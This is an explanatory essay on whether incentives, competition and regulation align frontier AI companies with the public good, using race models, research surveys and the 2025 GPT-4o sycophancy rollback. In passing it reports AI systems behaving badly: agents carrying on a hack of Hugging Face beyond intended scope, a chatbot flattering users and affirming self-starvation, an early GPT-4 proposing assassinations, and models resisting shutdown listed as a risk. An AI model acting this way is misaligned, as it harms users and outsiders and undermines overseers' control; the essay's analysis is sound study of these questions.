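# Political alignment of AI companies: whether incentives and regulation can make them serve the public good

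## What it means for an AI company to be politically aligned

A company that builds artificial intelligence (AI) is politically aligned when incentives, institutions and law lead it to act for the good of society. The term is modeled on the older "technical alignment", which means making an AI system pursue the goals that its developer or operator intends. A chatbot that invents court cases when a lawyer asks for real ones is an example of a technical alignment failure. If the company knows about the invented cases but sells the chatbot to law firms anyway because a fix would delay the launch, that is also a failure of political alignment.

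The difference matters most for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. They decide what to train, how much testing is enough and when to release, and those decisions affect people who never bought their products.

Two invented cases show that a company can achieve technical alignment without political alignment, or the reverse. Suppose a developer sells health insurers an assistant that handles claims, and trains it to lower payouts without lying or breaking any rule. In training, the assistant learns that politely requesting one more document makes many sick people give up. The developer reads the logs, finds the behaviour it asked for and signs up more insurers. A second developer has a strict regulator and owners who don't press for quick profits. Its assistant is supposed to help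 pharmacists catch dangerous drug combinations, and the company publishes its tests and lets outsiders check them. But the people who rated the assistant's answers during training preferred confident ones, so it learned to sound sure, and it clears a combination that kills a patient. New laws would do little for the second company, which already wanted the right thing, and better training methods would only make the first company's assistant more effective at getting sick people to give up their claims.

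Researchers who study chatbots also use "political alignment" to mean partisan leaning. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) uses the term this way in reporting where language models land on the Political Compass, a questionnaire with economic left-right and libertarian-authoritarian axes. The larger models mostly came out on the libertarian left. A chatbot's opinions may well matter to the public, but they are a separate subject from the company's conduct, since a company could release a perfectly neutral chatbot and still skimp on safety.

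### Whose goals count

The closest scholarly precursor to the idea comes from economics. In *Aligned with Whom*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) divide the alignment problem by whose goals an AI system serves. A system has direct alignment when it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, their term for whoever creates, runs and controls it. It has social alignment when its goals are consistent with society's broader goals and take into account the welfare of everyone the system affects. Many well-known definitions of alignment do not make this distinction. For example, defining it as getting machines to do "what we want" leaves open whether "we" means the person using the machine or all of humanity.

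The two differ because of externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people who are not party to the decision that causes them. Factory smoke is the textbook case. Korinek and Balwit's AI examples include surveillance of people who never agreed to it, hiring software that discriminates against applicants, and a social network whose recommendations increase both engagement and political polarization. Externalities can also be good. A tool that speeds up scientific discovery may be worth far more to the world than to the firm that sells it, in which case the firm has too little reason to build it.

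A socially aligned company can still cause some harm. A system that displaces some jobs may be well worth having if society would choose that balance of gains and losses. Some losses to outsiders don't count against a company at all. When one developer wins customers from another by making a better product, the rival loses heavily, but most societies accept that because consumers gain.

Operators have a strong incentive to work on direct alignment, because a system that ignores its operator is no use to them. They have no comparable incentive to work on social alignment. A perfect altruist, who valued each stranger's welfare as much as their own, would pursue it unprompted, but few people are like that. Informal pressure from employees, customers and shareholders helps, but it reaches a corporation only through the people inside it. Korinek and Balwit therefore conclude that complex societies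 also need laws that impose bans, minimum standards and taxes, provide subsidies, and give injured people rights they can enforce in court.

The law also has to keep up with technology. Few people saw a need for legal limits on mass surveillance when watching one suspect took a team of officers. Automation changed that by making surveillance cheaper. A company can therefore go wrong either by breaking society's existing norms or by causing a harm that those norms do not yet cover. An assessment that checks only whether a developer obeys the law will miss harms of the second kind.

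Economists have a standard picture for this kind of trouble. In a principal-agent relationship one party, the principal, delegates a task to another, the agent, who may have goals of its own and usually knows things the principal does not. Shareholders and managers are the usual example. Alignment researchers cast the AI system as the agent, but the picture works one level up as well, with society as the principal and the developer as the agent. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, lists three information gaps that cause trouble in such relationships, and all three fit AI companies:

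- The principal cannot see what the agent does. How long did the safety tests really run?
- The principal cannot tell in advance what the agent is like. Does the company mean its mission statement?
- The principal cannot prove to a court or regulator what it has good reason to believe.

LaCroix points out that, in economic theory, these gaps can produce bad results even when both sides have the same incentives. Good intentions among a company's leaders therefore don't guarantee good results.

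The philosophers Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling, who both work for Google, a frontier AI developer, count the system, its user, its developer and society at large as the four parties to an AI assistant. On their account, an assistant is misaligned when it disproportionately favours one party at another's expense. The user may gain at society's expense by using the assistant to dominate other people, or the developer may gain at the user's expense through manipulation. The most important case for political alignment is a developer gaining at society's expense, for example by creating undue risk or weakening valuable institutions. A system may be misaligned in this way even while doing everything its developer and user want.

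The four-party scheme covers more than wrongdoing by companies. Society can also be at fault, for instance when a state restricts users' freedom too much in the name of national security, so more government control does not necessarily improve alignment. An assistant can also treat everyone properly and still lose money, because strong privacy protections deprive the developer of data it could have sold or trained on. If no company can afford to offer such an assistant, incentives and law would have to make it financially viable.

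Academic writers now tend to discuss these concerns as "sociotechnical alignment", which treats an AI system as one part of the companies, markets and states around it. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a system perfectly aligned with its organisation can still lead to bad outcomes if the organisation's goals clash with everyone else's. In its example, a user's desire for meaningful connection becomes an engagement metric in the recommender system, then "daily active users" in the company, then quarterly revenue on the market, and each step loses part of what the user wanted. The paper proposes aligning AI systems and institutions at the same time.

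The same authors warn that "sociotechnical alignment" could become an umbrella term that guides nobody. Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, give some support to that worry. They reviewed 281 language-processing papers on the subject, and when annotators labelled what each paper aimed to align AI with, the most frequent label was "underspecified". Most of that literature also concerns how a model should behave and leaves out the company behind it. Wa Nkongolo (2026), in *Pluralism in AI Governance*, includes the company by distinguishing the AI system from the organisation that deploys it and from the wider society. In this account, regulation is a "value translation layer" that turns democratic principles into binding duties such as mandatory impact assessments.

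A harmful outcome alone does not show that an AI company is politically misaligned. Großmann (2026) makes a similar point about AI systems in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*. If every harmful result counts as proof of misalignment, the term can explain any failure and nobody can test it. Negligence law has a better standard, which judges an act by what was knowable at the time. Großmann's example shows why this standard is needed. A small hacking group encounters an unfamiliar kind of software and asks an assistant to explain its architecture, interpret some logs and adapt some code. Each request is acceptable alone, but together they make the break-in possible. If the developer could not have seen the pattern, the cause is bad luck or bad engineering. Incentives become the likelier explanation if the developer's own staff had been describing the pattern for a year and management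 changed nothing.

### Who decides what is good for society

AI companies do not, at least in public, claim the right to decide alone what serves the public good. In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), OpenAI wrote that governments, researchers, workers, civil society, independent experts and the public should shape AI's future, and "not any one company or organization". There is good reason to hold OpenAI to that even if it means well. Korinek and Balwit observe that an altruist who acts on a mistaken or outdated idea of what society wants has become a dictator, and that the danger is serious wherever no democratic process can correct the mistake. Their warning applies to an AI developer that has a noble mission but answers to nobody.

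One way to define the good of society is by measured welfare. Economists use a social welfare function, a formula that gives every possible outcome a score. Suppose one way of introducing AI leaves the three people in a town with 10, 10 and 1 units of well-being, and another leaves them with 6, 6 and 5. The first is better under a utilitarian function, which adds up the units, because its total is 21 rather than 17. The second is better under a Rawlsian function, named after the philosopher John Rawls, which counts only the worst-off person, because that person has 5 units rather than 1. The method is useful because it requires a comparison between unlike things, such as cheaper medicine and lost jobs, which governments have to compare anyway. But calculation can't settle which formula to use. In practice, the method also tends to include what is easy to measure. If each unit of consumption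 is assumed to add the same well-being for everyone, the utilitarian function ranks outcomes by total consumption, however it is distributed.

A second answer is that a politically aligned company respects people's rights, which it may not trade away however large the gains elsewhere. A lender whose software discriminates by race cannot defend itself by pointing to cheaper loans for the majority. Rights are therefore easy to apply to the decisions they cover. The European Union's data protection law, for instance, gives people a right of access to information and a right to be forgotten. But rights give little guidance on many of the decisions a frontier developer faces, such as how many weeks of testing a new model needs.

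The third answer is to rely on a fair process. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that the task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection, rather than the "true" ones. The announcement of his Oxford talk, *A Matter of Principle* (2025), goes further and describes the principles that fair processes produce as themselves the right target for alignment. This approach fits how democracies handle other disagreements, and it gives those who lose a reason to accept the result.

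It also runs into a mathematical obstacle. Suppose three citizens rank three policies for a powerful model: open release, filtered release and no release. The first citizen prefers them in that order. The second prefers filtered, then none, then open. The third prefers none, then open, then filtered. Two of the three prefer open to filtered release, two prefer filtered to none, and two prefer none to open, so the majority's preferences form a circle. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that, with three or more options, no method of combining individual rankings into a consistent social ranking can meet a few modest conditions unless it lets one person dictate the result.

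Korinek and Balwit argue that when people only partly agree, an AI system can still be socially aligned, as far as that is possible, by respecting the preferences they share. For example, people may agree that A is better than both B and C but disagree about whether B is better than C. They see rights as a common way of writing down such partial agreement. Larger groups agree on less, which is a problem for companies that sell to the whole world. Near-universal agreement probably covers avoiding human extinction, keeping people involved in the gravest decisions made by autonomous weapons, and not replacing all human labour while leaving people without the means to live.

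A fair process has practical problems too. Großmann notes that it moves the difficulty from finding the right values to defining what is fair, and Edelman and colleagues note that democratic correction takes years or decades while the technology moves quickly. Companies can move faster by polling the public, training models on the preferences of paid raters, or writing a "constitution" of principles for the model to follow. Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov examined these three methods in a 2025 article and, according to MINT Lab's *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025), found that none gives a model's answers political legitimacy where people reasonably disagree. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) compares the raters to judges who apply vague principles with wide and mostly unexamined discretion, and warns of "alignment-washing", a false appearance of ethical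 compliance.

The disagreement between the three answers matters less for judging a company than it first seems. Hiding a known danger from the people exposed to it lowers welfare in most cases, violates their rights and would be rejected in any fair vote. We can condemn such conduct without a theory of the good, and it is the place to start. In an essay for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, Gabriel calls for public justification, respect for citizens' rights, and fair outcomes with particular attention to the worst-off, all together, where norms of justice apply to an AI system. On contested matters, such as how freely a model should talk about politics, the better test is whether the people affected had any way to influence the decision.

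### Whether alignment work is product work

Companies often respond to questions about the public good by pointing to their alignment research. The researcher Jessica Dai criticized that response in *The Artificiality of Alignment* (2023), an essay in the online magazine The Gradient. She focused on reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method behind ChatGPT. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the developer uses those predictions to adjust the chatbot. In Anthropic's variant, an AI compares the answers using written principles. OpenAI and Anthropic both aimed for answers that were helpful, honest and harmless.

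Dai finds it suspicious that this is also a recipe for a chatbot people will pay for. She remarks that focus groups were doing reinforcement learning from human feedback long before computer scientists were. She calls the need for revenue a "financial sidequest" and believes it turns alignment work into product development in disguise. Specifying values for a generally useful product is easier than specifying values that would prevent a catastrophe, and averaging people's judgments is easier than dealing with their disagreements. She argues that the result is a chatbot that sounds good but is not necessarily good. For example, some of the principles behind Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, favored the answer that "implies" that the system has only humanity's good at heart.

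She argues that an organisation's objectives differ from those of the people in it. She does not accuse the staff of greed or ask the companies to stop. Her evidence is mostly that the methods suit the product so well that coincidence seems unlikely. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a method can be both profitable and useful to the public, as seat belts are. Her argument about selection is stronger. Companies will do safety work that customers notice, but work against a slow, distant or widely shared harm has no buyer. Someone judging a company can look for such work directly by asking what it spends on problems that no customer complains about.

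Somebody has to be able to control AI systems, whoever governs them. A regulator that orders models to refuse help with biological weapons needs developers who can make a model refuse, and a public laboratory or a well-intentioned company would need the same techniques. Großmann cites an incident of 2026 in which OpenAI's agents took part in hacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the evaluation organisation METR, the agents recognised that the attack went beyond what anyone had intended but carried on. One gave as its reasons that the task was impossible and that its peers were doing it. Reforming the company's ownership would not by itself have stopped the agents. Grietzer (2024), writing for the AI Objectives Institute, a non-profit research group, adds that even the fear that AI will serve corporate greed assumes that AI is controllable, since a system that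 nobody can steer cannot be steered towards profit. Grietzer concludes that technical safety work and institutional reform are complementary.

This reply defends the research but not the companies, because control over a model serves whoever holds it. Tech Policy Press' *How LLM Alignment Can Help Counteract Big Tech's Centralization of Power* describes alignment as the step where a company decides what its model will reproduce and what it will silence, and suggests that engineers at Meta and xAI probably use it to steer their models' political answers. So the better technical alignment gets, the more depends on who directs the company. Part of the remedy may be to place some rules on the AI systems themselves, which Korinek and Balwit favour. One lending program is easier to check for bias than hundreds of loan officers, and requiring it to pass the check makes it harder for an unscrupulous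 lender to discriminate.

Grietzer would still object to a phrase like "political alignment", on the ground that it makes good institutions sound like a device for carrying out one preconceived goal. The warning is fair. No single measurement will show that a company is aligned with society, and a company can do well in one respect and badly in another. Anyone who has to judge a developer, or a set of rules for developers, does better with several plain questions:

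- **Do interests diverge?** Where does the company gain from something that costs outsiders, and how much of that cost does it bear?
- **What does competition do?** Would the company spend more on safety if it could be sure that its rivals would too?
- **Who can say no?** Which person or body can stop a release against the wishes of management, and has it ever done so?
- **Do promises hold?** When a commitment became expensive, did the company keep it or rewrite it?
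- **What does law add?** Which safeguards would survive a change of heart at the top?
- **Who shapes the law?** How much of the rulebook came from the companies that it binds?

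## Where a developer's interests match the public's and where they do not

Competition can push a careful developer into carelessness, but some decisions that harm outsiders would be profitable even for a developer with no competitors. To isolate those decisions, suppose there is only one developer, nobody is about to overtake it, and it cares only about profit. Which safety work would it still do?

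A developer that cared only about profit would take any safety measure that saved or earned it more than the measure cost. If its coding assistant sometimes deletes customers' files, customers leave, so the developer will pay to fix the fault. If the same assistant helps a fraudster write convincing emails to pensioners, the victims are not its customers and cannot leave. Usually only part of their loss, if any, reaches the developer, through bad press, fines, lawsuits or staff resignations. So for any safety measure, it matters both how much harm it prevents and how much of that harm the company would otherwise have borne.

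### A release that pays the company and costs society

Suppose a developer can earn a profit of $2 billion by releasing a new model now, but there is a 1% chance that criminals will use the model in an attack on hospitals and power grids that does $500 billion of harm to other people. The expected harm, meaning the average over many such gambles, is 1% of $500 billion, or $5 billion. If the company bears none of that harm, it gains $2 billion from the release, while society as a whole loses an average of $3 billion after counting the company's profit.

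When a company takes a risk with a 1% chance of causing a disaster, usually nothing happens, and the people who objected look foolish. A clean record is therefore weak evidence that a company handles the risk of rare disasters well.

The answer depends on the probability of the disaster, *p*, and on the share of the harm that reaches the company, *s*:

- Company's expected gain = $2bn − *s* × *p* × $500bn
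- Society's expected gain = $2bn − *p* × $500bn

Society breaks even when *p* is 0.4%. The company breaks even when *s* times *p* is 0.4%, so at a 1% risk it will release the model unless it expects to bear at least 40% of the harm, or $200 billion. Few companies could pay that, and none can lose more than it owns. Insurance may not fill the gap. Anthropic told investors in its October 2026 prospectus for a public share sale that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

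If a tenth of the harm reaches the company, the sums come out like this:

| Chance of disaster | Expected harm to others | Society's expected gain | Company's expected gain | Does it release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $25bn | −$23bn | −$0.5bn | No |
| 2% | $10bn | −$8bn | +$1bn | Yes |
| 1% | $5bn | −$3bn | +$1.5bn | Yes |
| 0.4% | $2bn | $0 | +$1.8bn | Yes |
| 0.1% | $0.5bn | +$1.5bn | +$1.95bn | Yes |

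The top two rows show how safety work can leave society worse off. At a 5% risk, the company keeps the model back out of self-interest. If its safety team cuts the risk to 2%, the company releases the model, and society goes from losing nothing to losing $8 billion on average. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, call this range of risks a "dangerous valley", where the system is safe enough to be profitable for its developer to release but still too dangerous for everyone else. They remain strongly in favour of safety research, but argue that somebody other than the developer may have to hold a release back until the research has gone far enough. They also suggest that developers redistribute any profits above some very high level, so that they have less to gain from taking the risk.

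Most decisions are smaller than whether to release at all. Suppose three more months of testing would halve the risk from 1% to 0.5%, and the delay would cost the company $1 billion. The testing would prevent $2.5 billion of expected harm, so it would be worthwhile for society. But a company that bears a tenth of the harm would save only $250 million by testing, so it skips the three months. This can happen even at a company with a large and competent safety team, because the team will have done all the work that was worthwhile for the company.

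The example understates the benefits of release because it counts only the company's profit. Customers usually gain more from a product than they pay for it. If their extra gain came to $4 billion, the release would leave society $1 billion better off, and a developer that held back for fear of bad headlines would be doing the public a disservice. But an average treats one $500 billion disaster as no worse than many small losses with the same total, and few people who lived through the disaster would agree.

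The bigger difficulty is that nobody knows *p*. At 0.3% the release is good for everyone and at 1% it is bad for society, but developers can hardly tell the two apart from a handful of tests before launch. The people who make the estimate usually work for the company that profits from a low one. Even if they are honest, they can underestimate *p* by reading ambiguous results hopefully.

### What companies choose to study

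Outsiders can see which safety research a company publishes, though they rarely see how it weighs up a release. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) used published research to look for the gap between profitable and unprofitable safety work. They found 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 on making AI systems unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse, and sorted each into the research area it fitted best. Because companies keep some work private, the researchers also considered how each area could benefit a company's reputation, its ability to comply with regulation, and the usefulness of its products.

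Research on human feedback, the training method behind ChatGPT, made up 39% of the papers. Interpretability, the study of how to work out a model's reasoning from its internal numbers, made up 24%. Another 13% were on keeping models reliable when they meet unusual or hostile inputs, and 11% were on testing for dangerous abilities or tendencies. Each of the other seven areas made up 4% or less.

Companies readily work on human feedback because it produces a chatbot that people will pay for, which is also why Jessica Dai was suspicious of it. They have less to gain from the neglected areas. One involves "model organisms", small models that researchers deliberately make deceptive so that they can study deception. A company that does this work may alarm the public and give regulators a reason to act. If something later goes wrong, the research may also be used in court as proof that the company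 knew of the danger. Delaney and colleagues found one paper in this area and none on the risks that arise when many AI systems interact, where it may be unclear which developer to blame. They found two on "safety by design", which seeks new kinds of AI that are safer from the start. That work could take many years, and its first products might well be less capable. They expected companies to go on neglecting all three areas unless governments, universities or charities paid for the work.

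Incentives don't fully explain these figures. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, and its researchers pioneered the work on model organisms, which pure profit-seeking doesn't easily explain. Delaney and colleagues deliberately left companies' values out of their analysis, partly because they expected profit to matter more as the stakes grew. Their search also relied partly on words in titles, so it missed some Google DeepMind papers on cooperation between AI systems. A count of papers also doesn't measure spending. Companies are especially likely to keep methods for resisting attacks secret, since publishing them could help attackers.

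In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) later compared research by five companies and six American universities on what happens after AI systems are released. They used a language model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from 9,439 on generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025, and searched titles and abstracts for words linked to risky uses. Only 4% of the companies' papers covered areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion or copyright. Companies wrote about nine papers on medical uses and eight on misinformation, while the universities wrote 53 on each. Six company papers dealt with risks to users' behaviour, such as flattery and persuasion. Neither companies nor universities had published a paper on addiction to chatbots or on the relationships people form with them.

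Strauss and colleagues plausibly blame commercial incentives. A company's own logs would show whether its product harms people, but publishing such findings would give evidence to anyone who wants to sue. However, the universities' figure was only 6%, even though they sell no chatbots, so part of the gap must have another cause, most obviously that academics cannot see the logs. Companies also devoted a larger share of their papers to safety and reliability than universities did, 16% against 12%.

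Strauss and colleagues criticise companies for focusing too much on speculative future dangers and too little on present ones, partly under the influence of ideas about human extinction. Delaney and colleagues worry instead that work on some future dangers brings no commercial reward. Both studies find that companies publish most on how a model behaves in the laboratory, where better behaviour also makes a better product.

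### Why safety can sell

If safety and product quality overlap enough, the incentive problem may be smaller than the invented example suggests. A bank that gives its customers an assistant wants one that doesn't make things up, leak account details or take instructions from a stranger's email. It will pay for those qualities, and its lawyers will check the contract. Delaney and colleagues make the same point about reliability, which lets a developer sell to hospitals, carmakers and others who can't tolerate unexpected behavior.

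Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has long argued that safety is good for business. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) cites his claim that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, and that the world needs the same thing to avoid disaster. The company's sales are consistent with this. By June 2026 Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) attributed the lead largely to Anthropic's early focus on business customers. The sales show that businesses liked the product, but not how much of the appeal was safety and how much was the models' ability to write code.

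Some people extend the argument beyond business customers and expect markets to do much to align developers with the public. They argue that companies mostly give customers what they want, because customers can go elsewhere or do without, and that law sets further limits. On this view, the character of future AI systems will depend mainly on consumer demand and regulation, and only a little on the private values of the people who run the laboratories. It therefore makes more sense to worry about market structure and institutions than about whether a particular chief executive is a good person. They concede that training costs favour a few very large firms, which makes an established developer harder to dislodge, and that its owners may grow rich enough to shape politics. But even a monopoly loses money when people stop finding its product worth the price.

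In its prospectus, Anthropic told investors that making AI safer requires more powerful AI, which is also what it sells, according to Reuters journalists in The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?* Nearly a third of the document lists risks, including models that resist being shut down. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading by a writer who follows the industry, concludes that the company played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. One would expect this in a document written for investors, because safety that wins customers is easier to advertise to them than safety that only costs money.

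The business scholar Bhaskar Chakravorti (2026) complains in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else, and he calls for a second prospectus. The imbalance is no sign of bad faith, because securities law exists to protect investors, but it makes the risk section a useful guide to which harms a company expects to suffer itself.

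### What customers do not pay for

Market incentives protect people best when the people at risk of harm are also the paying customers. A firm that buys a coding assistant gains nothing when the assistant refuses to help a terrorist, and it may be annoyed if the assistant also refuses legitimate work.

An early version of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, gives an idea of what serving only the customer would mean. Guest and colleagues recount that OpenAI first trained the model to be as helpful as possible, and then trained it to avoid harm. An outside tester who tried it between the two stages played an activist who wanted to slow AI down. The model suggested assassinating leading figures in the field and named them, which was helpful by the customer's standard. Nobody suggests that OpenAI meant to release that version, and the second stage of training shows that companies do pay for some protection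 of outsiders. But a story like that would have made headlines, and companies face no such embarrassment over harm that is slow or that nobody can trace to a particular model.

Customers can also want things that hurt them. In *The Alignment Problem Is Not New* (2023), the publisher Tim O'Reilly compares companies to machines with a single goal, profit. He argues that the people who are supposed to restrain companies share this goal because they are paid largely in stock, and he expects AI systems to inherit it from the companies that build them. His examples include drug makers that pushed opioids and internet companies that built addictive products. He overstates the case, since companies with the same kind of pay also make vaccines and smoke alarms. But his examples do show that people's willingness to buy a product doesn't prove it is good for them. OpenAI found in April 2025 that this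 was also true of its chatbot.

### How ChatGPT became a flatterer

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began sending out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and finished the next day. Users soon noticed that the chatbot praised almost anything they typed. Researchers call this sycophancy, a tendency to flatter people and agree with them even when they are wrong. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* retells a case reported by Bloomberg, in which a user who pretended to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger and the chatbot supplied them.

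OpenAI watched the reaction over the weekend and by Sunday had decided that the behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model reads before each conversation. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI's short first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not considered how people's interactions with the chatbot change over time. At the time, around 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

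OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, gives a fuller account of the training. OpenAI scores a model's answers during training on several signals, such as whether they are correct, safe and to users' liking. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and people tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them. The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked like an improvement when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believed that together they weakened the main signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

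Before launch, the new version did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small share of users who received it in a trial liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the tests that could delay a launch measured it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' concerns and launched the new version, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

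The company promised to test for sycophancy before future launches and to let problems of personality, honesty and reliability block a release even when quantitative results looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some versions early, to give its testers' impressions more weight, and to announce even small updates. It said it would change how it used feedback to favour long-term satisfaction.

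User complaints led OpenAI to reverse itself within days, without a regulator, and faster than one would have acted. But users caught the flattery because it was so crude. A version that was only a little too agreeable would have done just as well in the trial, and people might have gone on liking it for years. Incentives went wrong here even though the people at risk were OpenAI's own users, whose interests a company should find easier to serve than anyone else's.

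The episode was partly a technical failure, since OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged sycophancy and the training produced it anyway. But the company also chose to launch despite a warning, because it gave more weight to approval ratings. This account comes from OpenAI itself, and it contains no evidence that anyone set out to make the chatbot addictive. Giving weight to what people liked in the moment was enough to produce the flattery.

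### Advertising and time spent

Advertising makes this problem harder. Under a flat monthly subscription, a user who gets a good answer in a minute uses less of the developer's computing than one who chats all evening. With advertisements, the longer chat becomes more valuable to the developer, because each extra message is another chance to sell something.

In February 2026 OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT with adults in the United States on its free plan and its cheapest paid plan. It promised that advertisers would not influence the chatbot's answers or see people's conversations, and that it would not optimise ChatGPT for the time people spent using it. The same month Anthropic promised to keep advertisements out of Claude, arguing that advertising would give the company a reason to try to increase engagement.

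Outsiders can fairly easily check whether a chatbot favours a sponsor's products by asking it about them. A promise not to maximise the time people spend with a chatbot is much harder to check, because a developer can prolong conversations without instructing the model to do so. It can try two versions on the public and keep the one that people use more. OpenAI's 2025 account lists usage patterns, along with thumbs-up ratings, among the measures it considered in such trials, well before it had any advertisements to sell.

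Even a company without advertising has reasons to want attached users. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) quotes Anthropic's prospectus, which calls individual consumers a "powerful top-of-funnel engine". People who like Claude at home push for it at work, and their employers then pay far more than they did as individuals. The company also admits in the prospectus that nobody yet fully understands how regular use affects mental health, cognitive development and social behaviour. Depending on users' attachment gives a company some reason to make sure the product is good for them, but also some reason to avoid examining its effects too closely.

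Someone judging a developer can ask which measures the people who approve a new version see, and whether these include time spent or advertising revenue. They can also ask whether the company has ever dropped a version that users preferred because of its effect on them. OpenAI can point to one such case, although it acted only after the public had complained.

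## How competition changes the safety a company will pay for

The developer that skipped three months of testing had no competitors. The delay would have cost it $1 billion, and it bore only a tenth of the harm that testing would prevent. If the law made it bear half, testing would save it $1.25 billion, so it would test. But if it also had a rival with a similar model almost ready, some of its customers would move to the rival during the delay and stay there. Waiting might then cost it $3 billion, and it would skip the tests again. Society would lose much less than $3 billion from the delay, because those customers would still get a model from the rival.

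Economists and AI researchers study this pressure with race models, small mathematical games in which each player decides how much safety to give up for speed. The models are useful for working out which features of a race make it dangerous, but the numbers they produce aren't forecasts.

### A race between two teams

In the best-known model, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine teams competing to build the first truly powerful AI. Five things describe the race:

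- The number of teams, *n*.
- Each team's capability, *c*, or how good it is at building AI. This is a random number between 0 and µ (the Greek letter mu), with every value equally likely.
- The safety level that each team chooses, *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete precautions.
- The enmity between teams, *e*. At 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds. At 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.
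- What the teams know about their own and each other's capabilities.

Each team's score is its capability minus its safety level, *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. Safety can change a score by at most 1, so the race depends mostly on skill when µ is large and on cutting corners when µ is small. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team's own success is worth 1 to it, a rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

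If µ and enmity are both 1 and neither of two teams knows anyone's capability, including its own, each has an even chance of winning when both take complete precautions. If one team then lowered its safety level by 0.01, its chance of winning would rise from 50% to about 51%. Winning instead of losing is worth 1 to the team, so it would gain about 0.01. It would also lose 0.005, because the cut adds a 1% chance of disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain is larger than the loss, so the team benefits from lowering its safety level, and its rival has the same incentive.

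As both teams cut safety further, winning becomes less valuable, because the winner's AI is less likely to work. At a safety level of 0.6, another cut of 0.01 gains a team 0.006 and loses it 0.005. At 0.5 the gain and the loss are equal, so the teams stop cutting. This is a Nash equilibrium, where no player can do better by changing only its own choice. Each team still wins half the time, as it would have with complete precautions, but half of all races now end in disaster.

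With *n* teams that know nothing about capabilities, the same reasoning gives a safety level of µ/(*e* × *n*) and a chance of disaster of 1 − µ/(*e* × *n*). If µ is at least *e* × *n*, every team takes complete precautions.

A team with no rivals would also take complete precautions, since it would gain nothing by cutting them. The winner in this model suffers the disaster as much as anyone does, so this is a different problem from externalities. The winner still takes the risk because losing the race would be just as bad for it.

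How careful the teams are therefore depends heavily on how bad losing is. At an enmity of 0.5, where a rival's success is worth half as much as one's own, the two teams in the example both take complete precautions. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2026), by a philosophy teacher, disputes the usual description of the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by cheating whatever the other does. Armstrong's formulas give the objection some support, since at low enmity the best response to a careful rival is to be careful too. But company leaders sometimes talk as if enmity were high. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), rejects a halt to AI development partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

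### More rivals and more information

The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | µ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
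| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Adding teams makes the race more dangerous in every pair of rows. With five teams, each has only a one-in-five chance of winning, so it is unlikely to be the one that causes the disaster and has less reason to be careful. However, more teams can make the race safer when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With µ at 6 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster is about 2.1% for two teams and 0.5% for five, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

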